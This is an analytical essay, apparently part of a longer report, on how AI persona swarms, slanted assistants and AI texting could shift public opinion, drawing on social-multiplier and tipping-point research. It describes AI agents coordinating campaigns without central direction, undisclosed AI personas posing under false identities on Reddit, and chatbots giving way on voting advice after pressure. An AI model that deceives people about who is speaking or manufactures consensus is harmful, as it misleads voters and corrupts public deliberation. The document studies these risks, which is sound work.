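An operator who doesn't run a popular assistant has to reach people where they already talk. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI could make this far more effective than it was with earlier networks of automated accounts, which mostly repeated a script. The article, published in *Science*, is a forecast with policy proposals by more than 20 specialists in fields from network science to psychology. They did not measure a swarm's effect on anyone. They expect five capabilities to matter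 most.

The first is coordination, which could let one operator direct thousands of personas and change what they all say at once, while each adapts to its surroundings. Schroeder and colleagues think such groups might also develop their own norms, which nobody could find by examining a single agent. That would be a problem for defenders and for the operator, whose group might stop serving its intended aim.

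Swarms could also enter communities more easily. AI agents can work out who is connected to whom and what a group believes, then write the way its members do. This could help a persona gain acceptance, even though experiments have found that tailoring a message to an individual adds little persuasion. Members of a gardening forum, for example, have to accept a newcomer before they listen at all, and a persona that knows nothing about gardening won't last long.

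Older networks could be detected because their accounts posted the same words at the same times. Language models can give each persona its own vocabulary, interests and daily rhythm, which makes the personas harder to link to one another.

A swarm could continually test many versions of a message and keep whichever does best. Schroeder and colleagues imagine millions of small tests at machine speed, but acknowledge that the system can't improve without measurable feedback. Enough useful feedback may be hard to get. If people's ratings vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, it takes roughly 10,000 people per message to tell apart two messages whose effects differ by 1 point. A swarm usually can't ask for ratings, so it has to rely on likes, shares and replies. As with petition signatures, the messages that get the most likes may not be the ones that change people's minds.

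Finally, AI personas can persist. Human staff cost money and get tired, but a persona could discuss tomatoes for two years before mentioning a nuclear plant. Of the five, this has the least direct evidence, because experiments with repeated conversations have lasted only weeks.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that field experiments find modest shifts in attitude, if any, and that Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that human labour, blunt messages and slow adjustment held that operation back, and that AI removes those limits. But people scrolling through a feed may just be hard to persuade, in which case cheaper and better posts would help less than Schroeder and colleagues predict.

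### Synthetic consensus and lost independence

Synthetic consensus is a false appearance that many independent people agree. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* presents it as the central risk of swarms, ahead of false content. People often take a view's popularity as a sign that it is reasonable, or at least safe to express. A swarm can make a view look popular without saying anything false about the subject, because the deception is about who is speaking.

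An operator who runs several accounts can have a large effect on what people infer. Suppose that five regulars in a local forum report that the river near a plant has begun to smell, and that an honest resident is twice as likely to report this if the plant is polluting the river as if it isn't. Five independent reports multiply the odds of pollution by 2⁵ = 32. If one operator runs all five accounts and would have posted the reports whether or not the plant was polluting, they should not change the odds. A reader who takes the accounts for five neighbours will still multiply the odds by 32, which is a sound inference from what the reader can see.

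Groups lose something too. When many people estimate a quantity, their average often beats most individual estimates because errors in different directions cancel out. Schroeder and colleagues stress that this depends on the judgements being independent. If each person's error has the same variance and any two people's errors have correlation *ρ*, then *n* people are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

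independent ones. With no correlation, 1,000 people count as 1,000. With a correlation of just 0.1, they count as about 10, and adding another million people would hardly help.

People's errors were correlated long before AI, because people read the same newspapers and talk to one another. The harm from a swarm is the correlation it adds. Nobody has measured this added correlation, and it may be small in a town where everyone already gets their news from one television channel.

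A slant shared across an assistant's conversations does the same damage as a faked consensus, even though nobody is pretending. If most voters ask one assistant about a plant's safety, they will pick up its mistakes. The voters are real people giving their sincere opinions, but their agreement provides little more information about the plant's safety than the assistant's answer did.

### A swarm in simulation

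In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents would coordinate without a human directing them. They simulated a small social network of 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3. Ten were campaigners told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, based on profiles of real Twitter users from 2020, and half of these 40 agents leaned towards the campaign's side.

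The researchers varied what the campaigners knew and how they worked together. In one version, the campaigners shared only a goal. In another, they also knew which other agents were on their team. In a third, they met periodically to propose strategies, which a coordinating agent combined into a plan.

| Measure | Shared goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to one another's posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
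| Similarity of their posts (ordinary users: about 0.62) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared (ordinary users: 0.11) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

On several measures, campaigning agents that knew who their teammates were got most of the way to the results of agents that planned together. Orlando and colleagues infer that highly organised behaviour may not need central command. If so, an operator could set an aim and leave the rest to the agents.

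The word "emergent" in the title needs some qualification. The main text says the agents had no explicit guidelines for coordination, but the appendix describes the prompt for known teammates as adding explicit instructions to coordinate. Those instructions may explain part of the difference between the first two versions. But the campaigners favoured one another heavily even when they shared only a goal, which is better evidence of coordination that nobody arranged.

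The simulation is weaker evidence about influence on people. The simulated ordinary users ran on the same model as the campaigners, so the model was responding to its own writing. The simulation measured success by use of a hashtag, which people may adopt without agreeing with it. When the campaigners were better organised, ordinary users did not comment on campaign posts more often, and the campaign's audience did not become more diverse. Each version ran only three times.

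The campaigners' posts also sounded alike, and slightly more so as coordination increased. This fits poorly with the forecast that swarms will combine close coordination with human-like variety. Orlando and colleagues did not ask their agents to hide, and a larger or better-instructed swarm might be both coordinated and varied, but nothing in the simulation suggests that variety arises by itself.

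### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich placed AI-written personas among people who had not agreed to take part in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than a thousand AI-generated comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with millions of members. People post an opinion there and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta", which the researchers could use to measure success.

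The experiment compared three kinds of AI comment. The first responded only to the post. The second also used the poster's likely age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. The third came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. According to the team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the first kind earned deltas about 17% of the time, the second about 18% and the third about 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. The draft also states that no user had said they suspected the comments came from an AI.

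The nearly equal rates for generic and personalised comments agree with other evidence that a short profile adds little to persuasion. The advantage over humans is harder to interpret because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI replies, and the human figure includes comments that people wrote in seconds. Users can also award a delta for a minor correction, and the person awarding it had asked for counterarguments. The team decided not to publish the work, so it has not been peer reviewed.

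The experiment supports only the claim that AI personas can take part in a watchful community for months and have people say the personas changed their minds. It did not test a swarm, because the accounts argued separately and did not create an appearance of agreement.

The dispute over the study's ethics began when the researchers told the forum's moderators what they had done. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. Some of the comments were also written under false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The moderators complained to the university that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent. Reddit's chief lawyer called the work morally and legally wrong.

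The researchers replied that they had checked each comment for harm before it appeared, that the question was important to society, and that asking for consent would have spoiled the test. A university ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. One can accept the researchers' point about consent and still object to the invented rape victim, since testing whether an AI can argue well didn't require that history. The false identities also make the result harder to use, because nobody can tell how many deltas were awarded for the argument and how many for the supposed experience.

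### Assistants and swarms compared

The two routes suit different operators and fail in different ways.

| | Slanted assistant | AI swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Everyone who uses it, including in private | People who read the communities it enters |
| Trust | Comes from a record of useful answers | Each persona has to earn it, or borrow it from an apparent majority |
| Visibility | Each user sees only their own answers | The posts are public, but their common source is hidden |
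| Who can use it | The owner, or someone able to compel or infiltrate the owner | Anyone with enough money, accounts and access to a capable model |

The assistant's greatest advantage is its reach. A user may consult it several times a day about matters they would never raise in a forum, whereas a persona has to compete with every other post for attention. A swarm's advantage is that it can make a view look popular. An assistant could claim that everyone agreed with it, but users would have reason to doubt a claim from a single source.

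Outsiders can test an assistant for slant by asking it the same question many times from different accounts. This works well if every user gets the same slant, but poorly if the slant appears only with certain users or after months of conversation. Unlike private conversations with an assistant, posts from a swarm of accounts are visible to anyone, but observers must work out which posts come from the same operator.

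The consequences of exposure also differ. A company whose assistant turns out to be slanted may lose customers across its whole business, while a swarm's operator can abandon the personas and start again. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators would even welcome exposure, since people who learn that a forum is full of fake members may stop trusting the real ones.

Only a few companies own assistants with hundreds of millions of users, so a slant shared across an assistant's conversations concentrates influence in those companies. Schroeder and colleagues point out that freely downloadable models make swarms of AI accounts easier to run, so swarms could have many operators with conflicting aims. If two equally effective swarms pushed a forum in opposite directions, average opinion might not move, but the forum's real members would have a harder time hearing one another.

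A swarm might also reach people through an AI assistant that someone else runs. Language models learn from public text, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that personas could fill the web with fake discussions that developers later collect for training. An assistant that searches the web could pick up the same material immediately. The company running the assistant would then unknowingly pass on the swarm's slant to users who had never visited the forum where the discussions were posted.

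## How a community multiplies the effect

An operator does not have to reach every member of a community if the people it reaches persuade the rest. The social multiplier, *m*, represents this effect in the formula for a community's total shift, and the worked example assumed a value of 1.5. Its real size depends on how people respond to one another. If everyone drifts a little towards the average of those around them, the multiplier is modest and it hardly matters whom the operator persuades. But if people switch only once enough others have, the operator may win over the whole community or gain nothing.

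### How persuaded people carry a view further

Suppose the woman in the opening example has come to oppose the nuclear plant. She repeats her assistant's arguments to her sister, who trusts her and has never asked an AI about the plant. She puts a poster in her window, and a neighbour with private doubts about the plant finds them easier to voice. She also becomes a little cooler towards a friend who defends the plant, so the friend stops bringing it up with her.

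Psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with a group. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once, describes informational conformity as assuming that others are more likely to be right, and normative conformity as going along to gain acceptance or avoid social penalties. The sister conforms for the first reason and the friend for the second. The friend has not changed her mind and may speak up again when there is less pressure. Until then, her silence makes opposition to the plant look more common than it is. *The Influence of Group Psychology on Network Cluster Behavior*, a survey of college students, describes the same pattern online. Students join in boldly if they think most people agree with them, and may otherwise stay silent or conform.

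### When people follow the average

The simplest model of a group gives each person a leaning of their own and adds a weight *w* times the group's average view:

view = own leaning + *w* × group average

Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (2002), in *The Social Multiplier*, used a model of this kind to study crime, wages and student life. Suppose that an AI raises the leanings of 30% of a group by 3 points, which raises the group's average by 0.9 points. If *w* is 0.5, everybody then moves by half of that, which adds 0.45 points to the average, then another 0.225, and so on. With *D* for the direct change in the average and *T* for the total, the process settles when

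*T* = *D* + *wT*, which gives *T* = *D*/(1 − *w*)

The total effect here is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 points, because the social multiplier, 1/(1 − *w*), is 2. The people the AI persuaded end up 3.9 points higher, and everyone else ends up 0.9 points higher.

In this model, the average shift is the same whether the persuaded people are concentrated in a few communities or spread across many. Suppose there are 100 communities of 1,000 people, and an AI directly moves 30,000 people by 3 points. If it reaches 300 people in each community, every community rises by 1.8 points. If it instead reaches everyone in 30 communities, those 30 rise by 6 points and the other 70 don't change, so the average rise is still 1.8 points. Targeting helps only if some communities have a higher *w* than others because their members pay more attention to one another.

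Glaeser and colleagues point out that the multiplier is seldom large unless *w* is at least about a third. It is 1.1 when *w* is 0.1, 1.5 when *w* is a third, and 5 when *w* is 0.8. It also depends on people repeating what they hear from one another. If they passed on only what the AI had told them, the multiplier would be 1 + *w*, or 1.5 in the example instead of 2.

Friends resemble each other partly because they chose each other, which makes *w* hard to measure. Glaeser and colleagues avoided this problem with data from Dartmouth College, where new students got their roommates at random. Students had little influence on one another's academic results but more on whether they joined social groups. For joining groups, the multiplier was 1.4 on floors of eight students and 2.2 in dormitories of 28. Glaeser and colleagues also compared crime rates and got multipliers of 1.7 for counties, 2.8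 for states and 8.2 for the whole country. But nobody assigned people to counties at random, and the researchers say they don't necessarily believe such high figures.

None of these estimates is about political opinion. If a multiplier of 2 is a fair guess for a close community, the lasting shift of 1.2 points that the AI directly caused in the earlier example would grow to 2.4 points. That could matter in a close vote, but it is far from reversing a community's opinion.

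### When people wait for enough others

A threshold model can produce much larger changes. In sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 version, people adopt a behaviour only after a critical share of their peers have. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), a simulation study, credits his model with explaining how small disturbances can set off large cascades. For example, a forum member who speaks against the plant may start a quarrel if one member in ten opposes it, but the same remark is ordinary if one in three does.

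Suppose that nobody in the 100 communities opposes the plant at first, that each community has a tipping point of 25%, and that an operator can persuade 10,000 people.

| Where the 10,000 persuaded people are | Share of each community | Communities that tip | People who end up opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in each of 100 communities | 10% | 0 | 10,000 |
| 250 in each of 40 communities | 25% | 40 | 40,000 |
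| 240 in each of 41 communities, 160 in another | 24% or less | 0 | 10,000 |

The social multiplier is 4 in the second row and 1 in the others. In the linear model, an AI would gain nothing by concentrating on particular subcultures, so the claim that it would gain depends on thresholds.

Even with thresholds, concentrating on a few communities is not always best. If 20% of each community already opposed the plant, persuading 50 more people in each would be enough, so the operator could tip all 100 communities by persuading 5,000 people. But it would need to know how close each community was to its tipping point, which is much harder to learn than its size.

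The example also assumes that persuaded people hold the view firmly enough to influence others. An AI conversation that moves someone's agreement from 30 to 43 does not make them an opponent of the plant, and most of the movement disappears within months. An operator might avoid this problem by using personas, whose stated views don't change. The operator would need 334 of them to make up a quarter of a forum with 1,000 real members, or fewer if members judge the forum's opinion only by those who post.

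### A tipping point in the laboratory

The 25% figure comes from an experiment reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers split 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members were randomly paired, and both partners saw the same picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Members saw only their own partner's choice, but every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added planted participants who pushed a different name.

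The largest planted minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. In the five groups with less than 25%, some members switched to the new name but later went back, and on average 6% of the ordinary members were using it at the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, at least 72% were using it. In one pair of groups, one extra planted participant made the difference between failure and success.

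Damon Centola told Scientific American (*The 25% Revolution*) that a minority of 24% has very little effect, so a movement can be close to success without realising it. An operator would have the same trouble judging a campaign's progress, as would anyone trying to detect the campaign early from its effect on a community.

Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure. In the model they fitted to the experiment, people choose the name that has worked best in their last dozen or so encounters. If people remembered fewer than five encounters, a smaller minority would be enough. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), a review of the field, lists estimates from 3.5% to 40%, and *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) cites models in which the minority needed becomes vanishingly small.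 This range is too wide for anyone to use the theory to plan a campaign for a particular community.

Political beliefs also differ from the names that members chose for a face in the experiment. No name was more correct than another, members had no attachment to the old one, and they lost money whenever their names didn't match. Someone can oppose a nuclear plant all their life among neighbours who support it and face only a few arguments. The experiment is a better guide to conventions about what people say in public, such as whether a forum treats opposition to the plant as reasonable. Centola and colleagues suggest applications of this kind, including standards of civility and the Chinese government's use of undercover commenters to change the tone of online discussion. An operator who changed such a convention could change what a community says without changing how its members vote.

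Politics can also make it harder to move a group to a new convention. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues ran a coordination experiment around the 2020 American elections. After a norm had formed, they gave participants an incentive to switch to a new one. An earlier version of the paper, *Group Identities Make Fragile Tipping Points*, reports that groups switched rapidly when the choices had neutral labels. Other groups had the same payoffs but saw partisan images attached to the choices, and these images hindered the switch, according to Ehret's summary, *Group identities make social tipping unreliable*.

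### AI members that adapt

Planted participants who never change their answer are a crude model of AI personas, which can adjust to a group. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had mixed groups of people and AI agents describe the same abstract shape for 40 rounds, in random pairs. They measured agreement by how similar the final descriptions were. Compared with groups of people alone, agreement was 8% stronger when one member in eight was an AI, 23% weaker when a third were, and about 15% weaker when half were. When three quarters were AIs, agreement recovered but followed the agents' way of describing things. These groups settled on words such as "triangle" and "square", whereas groups with one AI in eight settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit".

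The agents had this influence without any plan. They ran on the same model, so they began with similar descriptions, and they changed their descriptions less than people did. People at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI, but their resistance faded as it became the group's usual wording. In groups that were one third AI, the researchers also told some agents to be more stubborn. Those agents had more influence on the ideas in the final descriptions, but their groups reached less agreement.

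A third is more than the share that tipped the groups in the naming experiment, yet here it mostly produced disagreement. The tasks differ, since people can describe a shape in countless ways and need not match a partner exactly. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a community shifts steadily from its own view to the operator's as the number of personas grows. Over a wide range of persona numbers, the community may only agree on less, which would suit an operator who wanted to divide it.

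### What a unanimous group does to one person

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after others, all working for him, had given the same wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with about 200 students in Switzerland, each of whom heard four planted participants answer first. The students gave the group's wrong answer 33% of the time, or 25% when a correct answer earned them a Swiss franc.

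The students then answered five political questions aloud in the same way. The share who said yes was on average 38 percentage points higher when the group said yes than when it said no. For example, 72% agreed that trade unions should have more power when the group agreed, compared with 29% when it disagreed. Nobody answered these questions alone, so the 38 points combine the effect of a group saying yes with the effect of a group saying no. If the two effects were equal, each was about 19 points.

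Franzen and Mader also describe a 1955 experiment by Richard Crutchfield that did include people who answered alone. Of these, 19% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those who believed the rest of their group agreed. Only 90 people took part, but they answered anonymously, which makes embarrassment a less likely explanation.

These effects look larger than the 13 points that a conversation with an AI produces, but they are changes in the share of people who say yes, while the 13 points are a change in an average rating of agreement. Franzen and Mader also asked mild, general questions, which they note the students may rarely have thought about. Someone who had argued about nuclear power for years would probably be harder to move. There is some evidence that such changes can last after the group is gone. *The effects of information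 and social conformity on opinion change*, a study of political discussion groups, cites an experiment in which people who had faced a group that unanimously disagreed with them still held changed political attitudes afterward.

A group of AI agents can also put pressure on people who know the agents are AI, but adding more agents may backfire. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), 94 people discussed two social topics with one, three or five agents. Agents that disagreed with people could move them closer to the agents' view, but with five agents, more people rejected the arguments and moved further from that view.

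### Why several sources matter

A person can catch a cold or learn a football score from just one other person. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call things that spread this way simple contagions. If each contact passes on a simple contagion with probability *P*, the chance of catching it after *E* contacts is 1 − (1 − *P*)ᴱ, so 20 contacts at 5% each give a 64% chance, even if all 20 are with the same carrier. A complex contagion, such as joining a risky protest, spreads only if a person encounters it from two or more sources, and repeated contacts with the same source count as one.

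Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might need several sources before they adopt a belief or behaviour. A story is more credible when different people tell it. Behaviour seems more legitimate when friends have already adopted it. Joint action is worthwhile only if enough people take part. Emotions build up when people gather.

The distinction shows a weakness of the long relationship as a way to influence someone. An assistant that raises its doubts about the plant every morning for six years is still a single source. That may be enough to change its user's private opinion but not to get her to speak against the plant at a public meeting. If the assistant has also persuaded her sister and two friends, she hears the same doubts from three people who sincerely hold them. A swarm can supply the extra sources itself through synthetic consensus.

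### How a view crosses between subcultures

Communities overlap because people belong to more than one. A member of the gardening forum who also belongs to a parents' group can carry news from one to the other. But if the parents need to hear a view from three people before they adopt it, one shared member isn't enough to spread it, though three who know the same parents could be. Centola and Macy therefore argue that the spread of a complex contagion depends on the width of the bridge between two communities, meaning the number of ties in it. *Complex contagions* (2022) adds that wide bridges used to depend on geography, but social media now allows them to form between distant groups.

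Others dispute how much width matters. Centola and Macy assume that people never adopt anything below their threshold. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) allow for some randomness in people's choices and conclude that long ties between distant groups speed up the spread. If a few parents take up a view after hearing it from one person, they can become the second and third sources for everyone else.

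In the threshold example, tipping could also spread between communities through shared members. An untouched community of 1,000 would tip too if 250 of its members also belonged to communities that had tipped, and brought the view with them. But they might not bring it, because someone who goes along with one group to keep the peace has the same reason to go along with the next, which may hold the opposite view.

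Even when a view reaches people, they may reject it because of who expresses it. *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures* found that people in three cultures tend to reject criticism of their group from an outsider but are much more likely to accept the same criticism from a member. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which people conformed more to a majority from their own group.

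A campaign against the plant might therefore need a message about river water for anglers, one about public debt for a taxpayers' association and one about weapons for a peace group, each from someone who seems to belong to the group. The operator could have an AI write all of these with little effort, but risks having them compared by people who belong to two of the groups.

### Belief cascades among AI agents

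Researchers can rarely trace how a view spreads from person to person through a real community. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) did so with AI agents. The researchers copied the connections in five Twitter networks of 18 to 42 users and put an agent in each user's place. The agent with the most followers had to argue for a policy. The others read posts, commented, shared and liked for ten rounds, and after each round the researchers measured these agents' support for the policy on a scale from 0 to 1. In half of the 4,400 runs, a second agent argued against the policy.

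With two persuaders, seeing one side's own posts was associated with a total movement of roughly 0.16 to 0.32 towards that side. Seeing posts relayed by other agents was associated with a movement of about 0.05 at most. This suggests that agents that weren't told to persuade can still pass on influence. If the figures reflect cause and effect, though, relays add only a little to the persuaders' direct influence. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a relayed post from one side had about as much effect as an original.

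The results for a single persuader are harder to interpret. In the four sparser networks, between 69% and 83% of the agents moved noticeably towards its view, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest network. Yet agents that saw more of its posts did not move further, so it is unclear what moved them. Fewer than 0.2% of the agents' messages stated a reversal of view, so somebody who read only the messages would have missed most of the movement.

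Unlike the members of a human community, all the agents in a run used the same model, and this affects the results. When two persuaders competed, opinions settled close to the view that the model gave when asked outside any network. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports an extreme case, in which a population of Llama 3.1 agents dropped an established name for one that the model preferred, although no minority was pushing it. Such a shift comes largely from a bias that all the agents share, even though it looks like social influence.

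The belief-cascade results were not checked against data from people. The simulated agents had no friendships at risk and no personal experience to weigh against a post. A simulation can be used to work out what follows if people respond to one another in a given way, and to test monitoring methods, but not to find the value of *w* in a gardening forum or whether the forum has a tipping point.

### What holds a community back

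Some members never change their views, whatever the others do, and in the linear model they weaken everyone's influence. If they make up a share *s* of the group, the multiplier falls from 1/(1 − *w*) to 1/(1 − (1 − *s*)*w*). With *w* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.2, it falls from 2 to about 1.7. A stubborn member may matter more when everyone else seems to agree. Asch found that people followed the group far less often when one other person gave the correct answer.

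Rival persuaders can cancel each other out on average but still leave individual opinions less stable. In the belief-cascade simulation, adding a rival roughly tripled the share of GPT-4o agents that began neutral and then swung back and forth. A rival also has an advantage near a tipping point. In the threshold example, the operator needed 10,000 people to tip 40 communities. A rival could stop the whole campaign by winning back ten people in each community before it tipped, or 400 in total, which would leave every community at 24%. Neither side could easily tell which communities were that close, though.

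When groups define themselves against each other, moving one toward a position can push the other away from it. *Behavioral change after policy intervention under the joint presence of ingroup conformity* gives the example of somebody who wants to match their own party's position on vaccination and also to differ from whatever the other party does. In the linear model, suppose there are two groups of equal size, and each person gives a weight of 0.5 to their own group's average and −0.2 to the other group's. If an AI directly raises the first group's average by 0.9 points, that group ends up 2.1 points higher. But the second group ends up 0.9 points lower, further from the position the operator is promoting, so the average across both rises by only about 0.6 points. If the second group had ignored the first, the first group would have risen by 1.8 points and the overall average by 0.9.

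Communities can also multiply resistance to persuasion. *The Misleading count* reports three experiments that added a tally beside the "like" count on partisan posts, showing how many people had marked each post as misleading. When the tally came from people's own side, the number who said they would probably share the post fell by 25%, compared with 5% for a reminder about accuracy. In the less polarised British sample, a tally from people's own side showed no advantage. The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they actually shared posts.

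The effect of discovering the campaign depends on when members do so. Before a community tips, removing the personas may be enough to reverse the change, because in the naming experiment people who had switched went back when the minority was too small. After it tips, real members sustain the new convention by expecting it of one another. Under the model, they would keep it even if every persona disappeared, until another committed minority grew large enough to tip the community back. People may drop a view in disgust when they learn how it reached them, but those who heard it from a sister or an old friend may not connect it with the campaign.

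## Why exposure is hard to avoid

AI influence can be easy or hard to avoid, depending on how it reaches people. Someone who fears a cult or distrusts a drug can stay away from it without giving up much else. Lead in petrol was harder to avoid, because people who never drove still breathed the fumes from other people's cars.

The last premise of the larger argument is that most people can't avoid AI's influence without giving up more than they would accept. AI reaches people through assistants they choose to use, software with AI built in, messages they never asked for, and friends or colleagues whom it has already influenced. How much people would give up by refusing differs in each case. People also can't refuse influence they don't recognise, so even influence that would be easy to ignore may be unavoidable.

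### Assistants people choose to use

About half of American adults don't use chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, found that 49% used chatbots and 24% used them daily. ChatGPT was the most popular, used by 44% of adults, followed by Gemini at 24%. Among non-users, 60% cited lack of interest as a major reason and 54% cited worries about their personal information, while only 29% cited not knowing how to use them. About two thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year, and by their own account they lose little by not using chatbots.

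Giving up an assistant is harder for people who already rely on one. In the same survey, 61% of users said chatbots made them more productive, and 58% said chatbots kept them better informed. 38% of employed adults used one for work, and an employee whose colleagues all work faster with an assistant may not feel free to refuse one. The woman in the opening example would also lose six years of stored context if she quit. She could switch to a rival company's assistant, but she would have to explain her divorce and her mother's illness again.

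Few people rely on chatbots for politics. According to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), 8% of adults were using them in mid-October to find information about the midterm elections. Of that group, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood, and 40% (about 3% of all adults) wanted suggestions about how to vote. Use was higher among people under 50 (11%) than among older people (4%).

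People who use chatbots this way sometimes have no good alternative. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Other voters told NPR they used chatbots for minor local offices, which few newspapers still cover. Without the chatbot, they might have to guess or leave that part of the ballot blank.

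Voters who want information from an assistant but not advice can easily end up with both. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, including a claim to be in a hurry, all but Gemini listed candidates who matched the voter's stated views. The refusals were weak, but the test doesn't show that the chatbots changed anyone's preferences, because the lists followed the preferences the reporters had given them.

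Switching to a company with a good reputation would not remove every operator either. NPR also reports that campaigns now write web pages for chatbots to find and repeat. One voter in Nashville checks one chatbot's answers against another's. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that this was better than asking the same model twice, but that he had seen no evidence it works. The check would fail whenever both chatbots drew on the same planted page.

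### AI built into search, feeds and writing tools

More Americans read AI text in search results than use a chatbot. In the February survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, 30% did not, and 10% weren't sure. Since 49% used chatbots, at least 11% of adults read AI summaries without using one. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) found a similar share in browsing records, with about six in ten people visiting a search page with an AI summary in a single month.

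Scrolling past a summary takes only a second, but readers have to do it on every search, even late at night when they just want the answer and the summary is the first thing they see. The 10% who weren't sure whether they read such summaries would probably struggle to avoid them.

The pages below the summary may be AI-written too. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on 10,000 English-language webpages collected in July 2026 for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* The software found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of all the pages and in more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. It also flagged about 1% of .com pages from early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, so perhaps one percentage point of the 10% is false positives.

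AI text was much rarer on university and government sites than on .com sites. In samples from early 2026, the software flagged about 1% of university and government pages, hardly more than it would flag by mistake, compared with about 9% of .com pages. Someone who read only university and government pages could avoid most AI writing, but they would have to give up shops, local news, hobby sites and nearly everything else they use the web for.

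On social media the share varies even more. Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, collected just over a million posts of more than 50 words from people who had installed its browser extension. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports that 13.8% of these posts were fully AI-generated, rising to a quarter of those over 250 words. LinkedIn had the highest share, at more than 40% of its long posts. On Reddit, 98.1% of replies were human-written, but 11.6% of opening posts, which get a larger audience, were AI-written. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) describes an earlier estimate that about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024 were AI-generated.

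Pangram has a commercial interest in reporting high figures, and people who install an AI detector may not read the same things as everyone else. The sample also leaves out the short comments that make up much of social media. Still, the pattern is plausible, because LinkedIn has a button that rewrites users' posts with AI.

That button shows why the amount of AI-written text is a poor measure of AI influence. Most of those posts presumably come from real people saying something of their own, and a post about a promotion doesn't serve any operator's aims. The risk comes from the tool itself. In experiments with slanted writing assistants, the suggestions shifted writers' own opinions, even when the writers rejected them. Writers can turn such a tool off, but their readers have no control over whether it was used.

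### Messages nobody asked for

In the 2026 midterms, campaigns also used AI to contact voters directly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that use language models to hold thousands of text conversations a day, record what voters care about, and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, called himself "personally pretty against AI" and wanted limits on new data centres, but he adopted the chatbots as another way to make people feel heard. If reluctant candidates are using these chatbots, voters will probably receive more of the texts.

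Most recipients ignore the texts. CBS News reports that one firm had sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 for every 100 texts. Vector Political, a firm that specialises in AI texting, gave KERA News similar figures in July, saying it had sent 2.5 million texts and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations (*Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*, 2026). It also said that 5–10% of people reply, and that 10–20% of those exchange ten texts or more. Together, these ranges imply that 0.5–2% of recipients have such long exchanges, which fits the other figures if the firm counts only longer exchanges as conversations.

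Even a generous estimate of the average effect is tiny. If each of the 35,000 conversations moved the voter by 13 points, as the leading models did with paid volunteers, the average across all 3 million texts would be 0.15 points. Using the roughly 2 points that remained months later, it would be about 0.02. These averages could understate the value to a campaign, which may care more about getting supporters to vote than about changing opinions. But persuasion has much less effect on average when people can easily ignore the texts or stop replying.

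People can't easily avoid receiving political texts. Stefanie Party, a Cleveland voter who gets up to five a day, told KERA News she has no idea who is on the other side. According to a Republican strategist in the same report, a human nearly always writes the first message and the AI takes over once the voter replies, so a voter who doesn't reply never talks to the AI. Most states don't require campaigns to disclose the switch to AI. Overuse also protects voters by making the texts less effective. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, said political texting worked until campaigns abused it.

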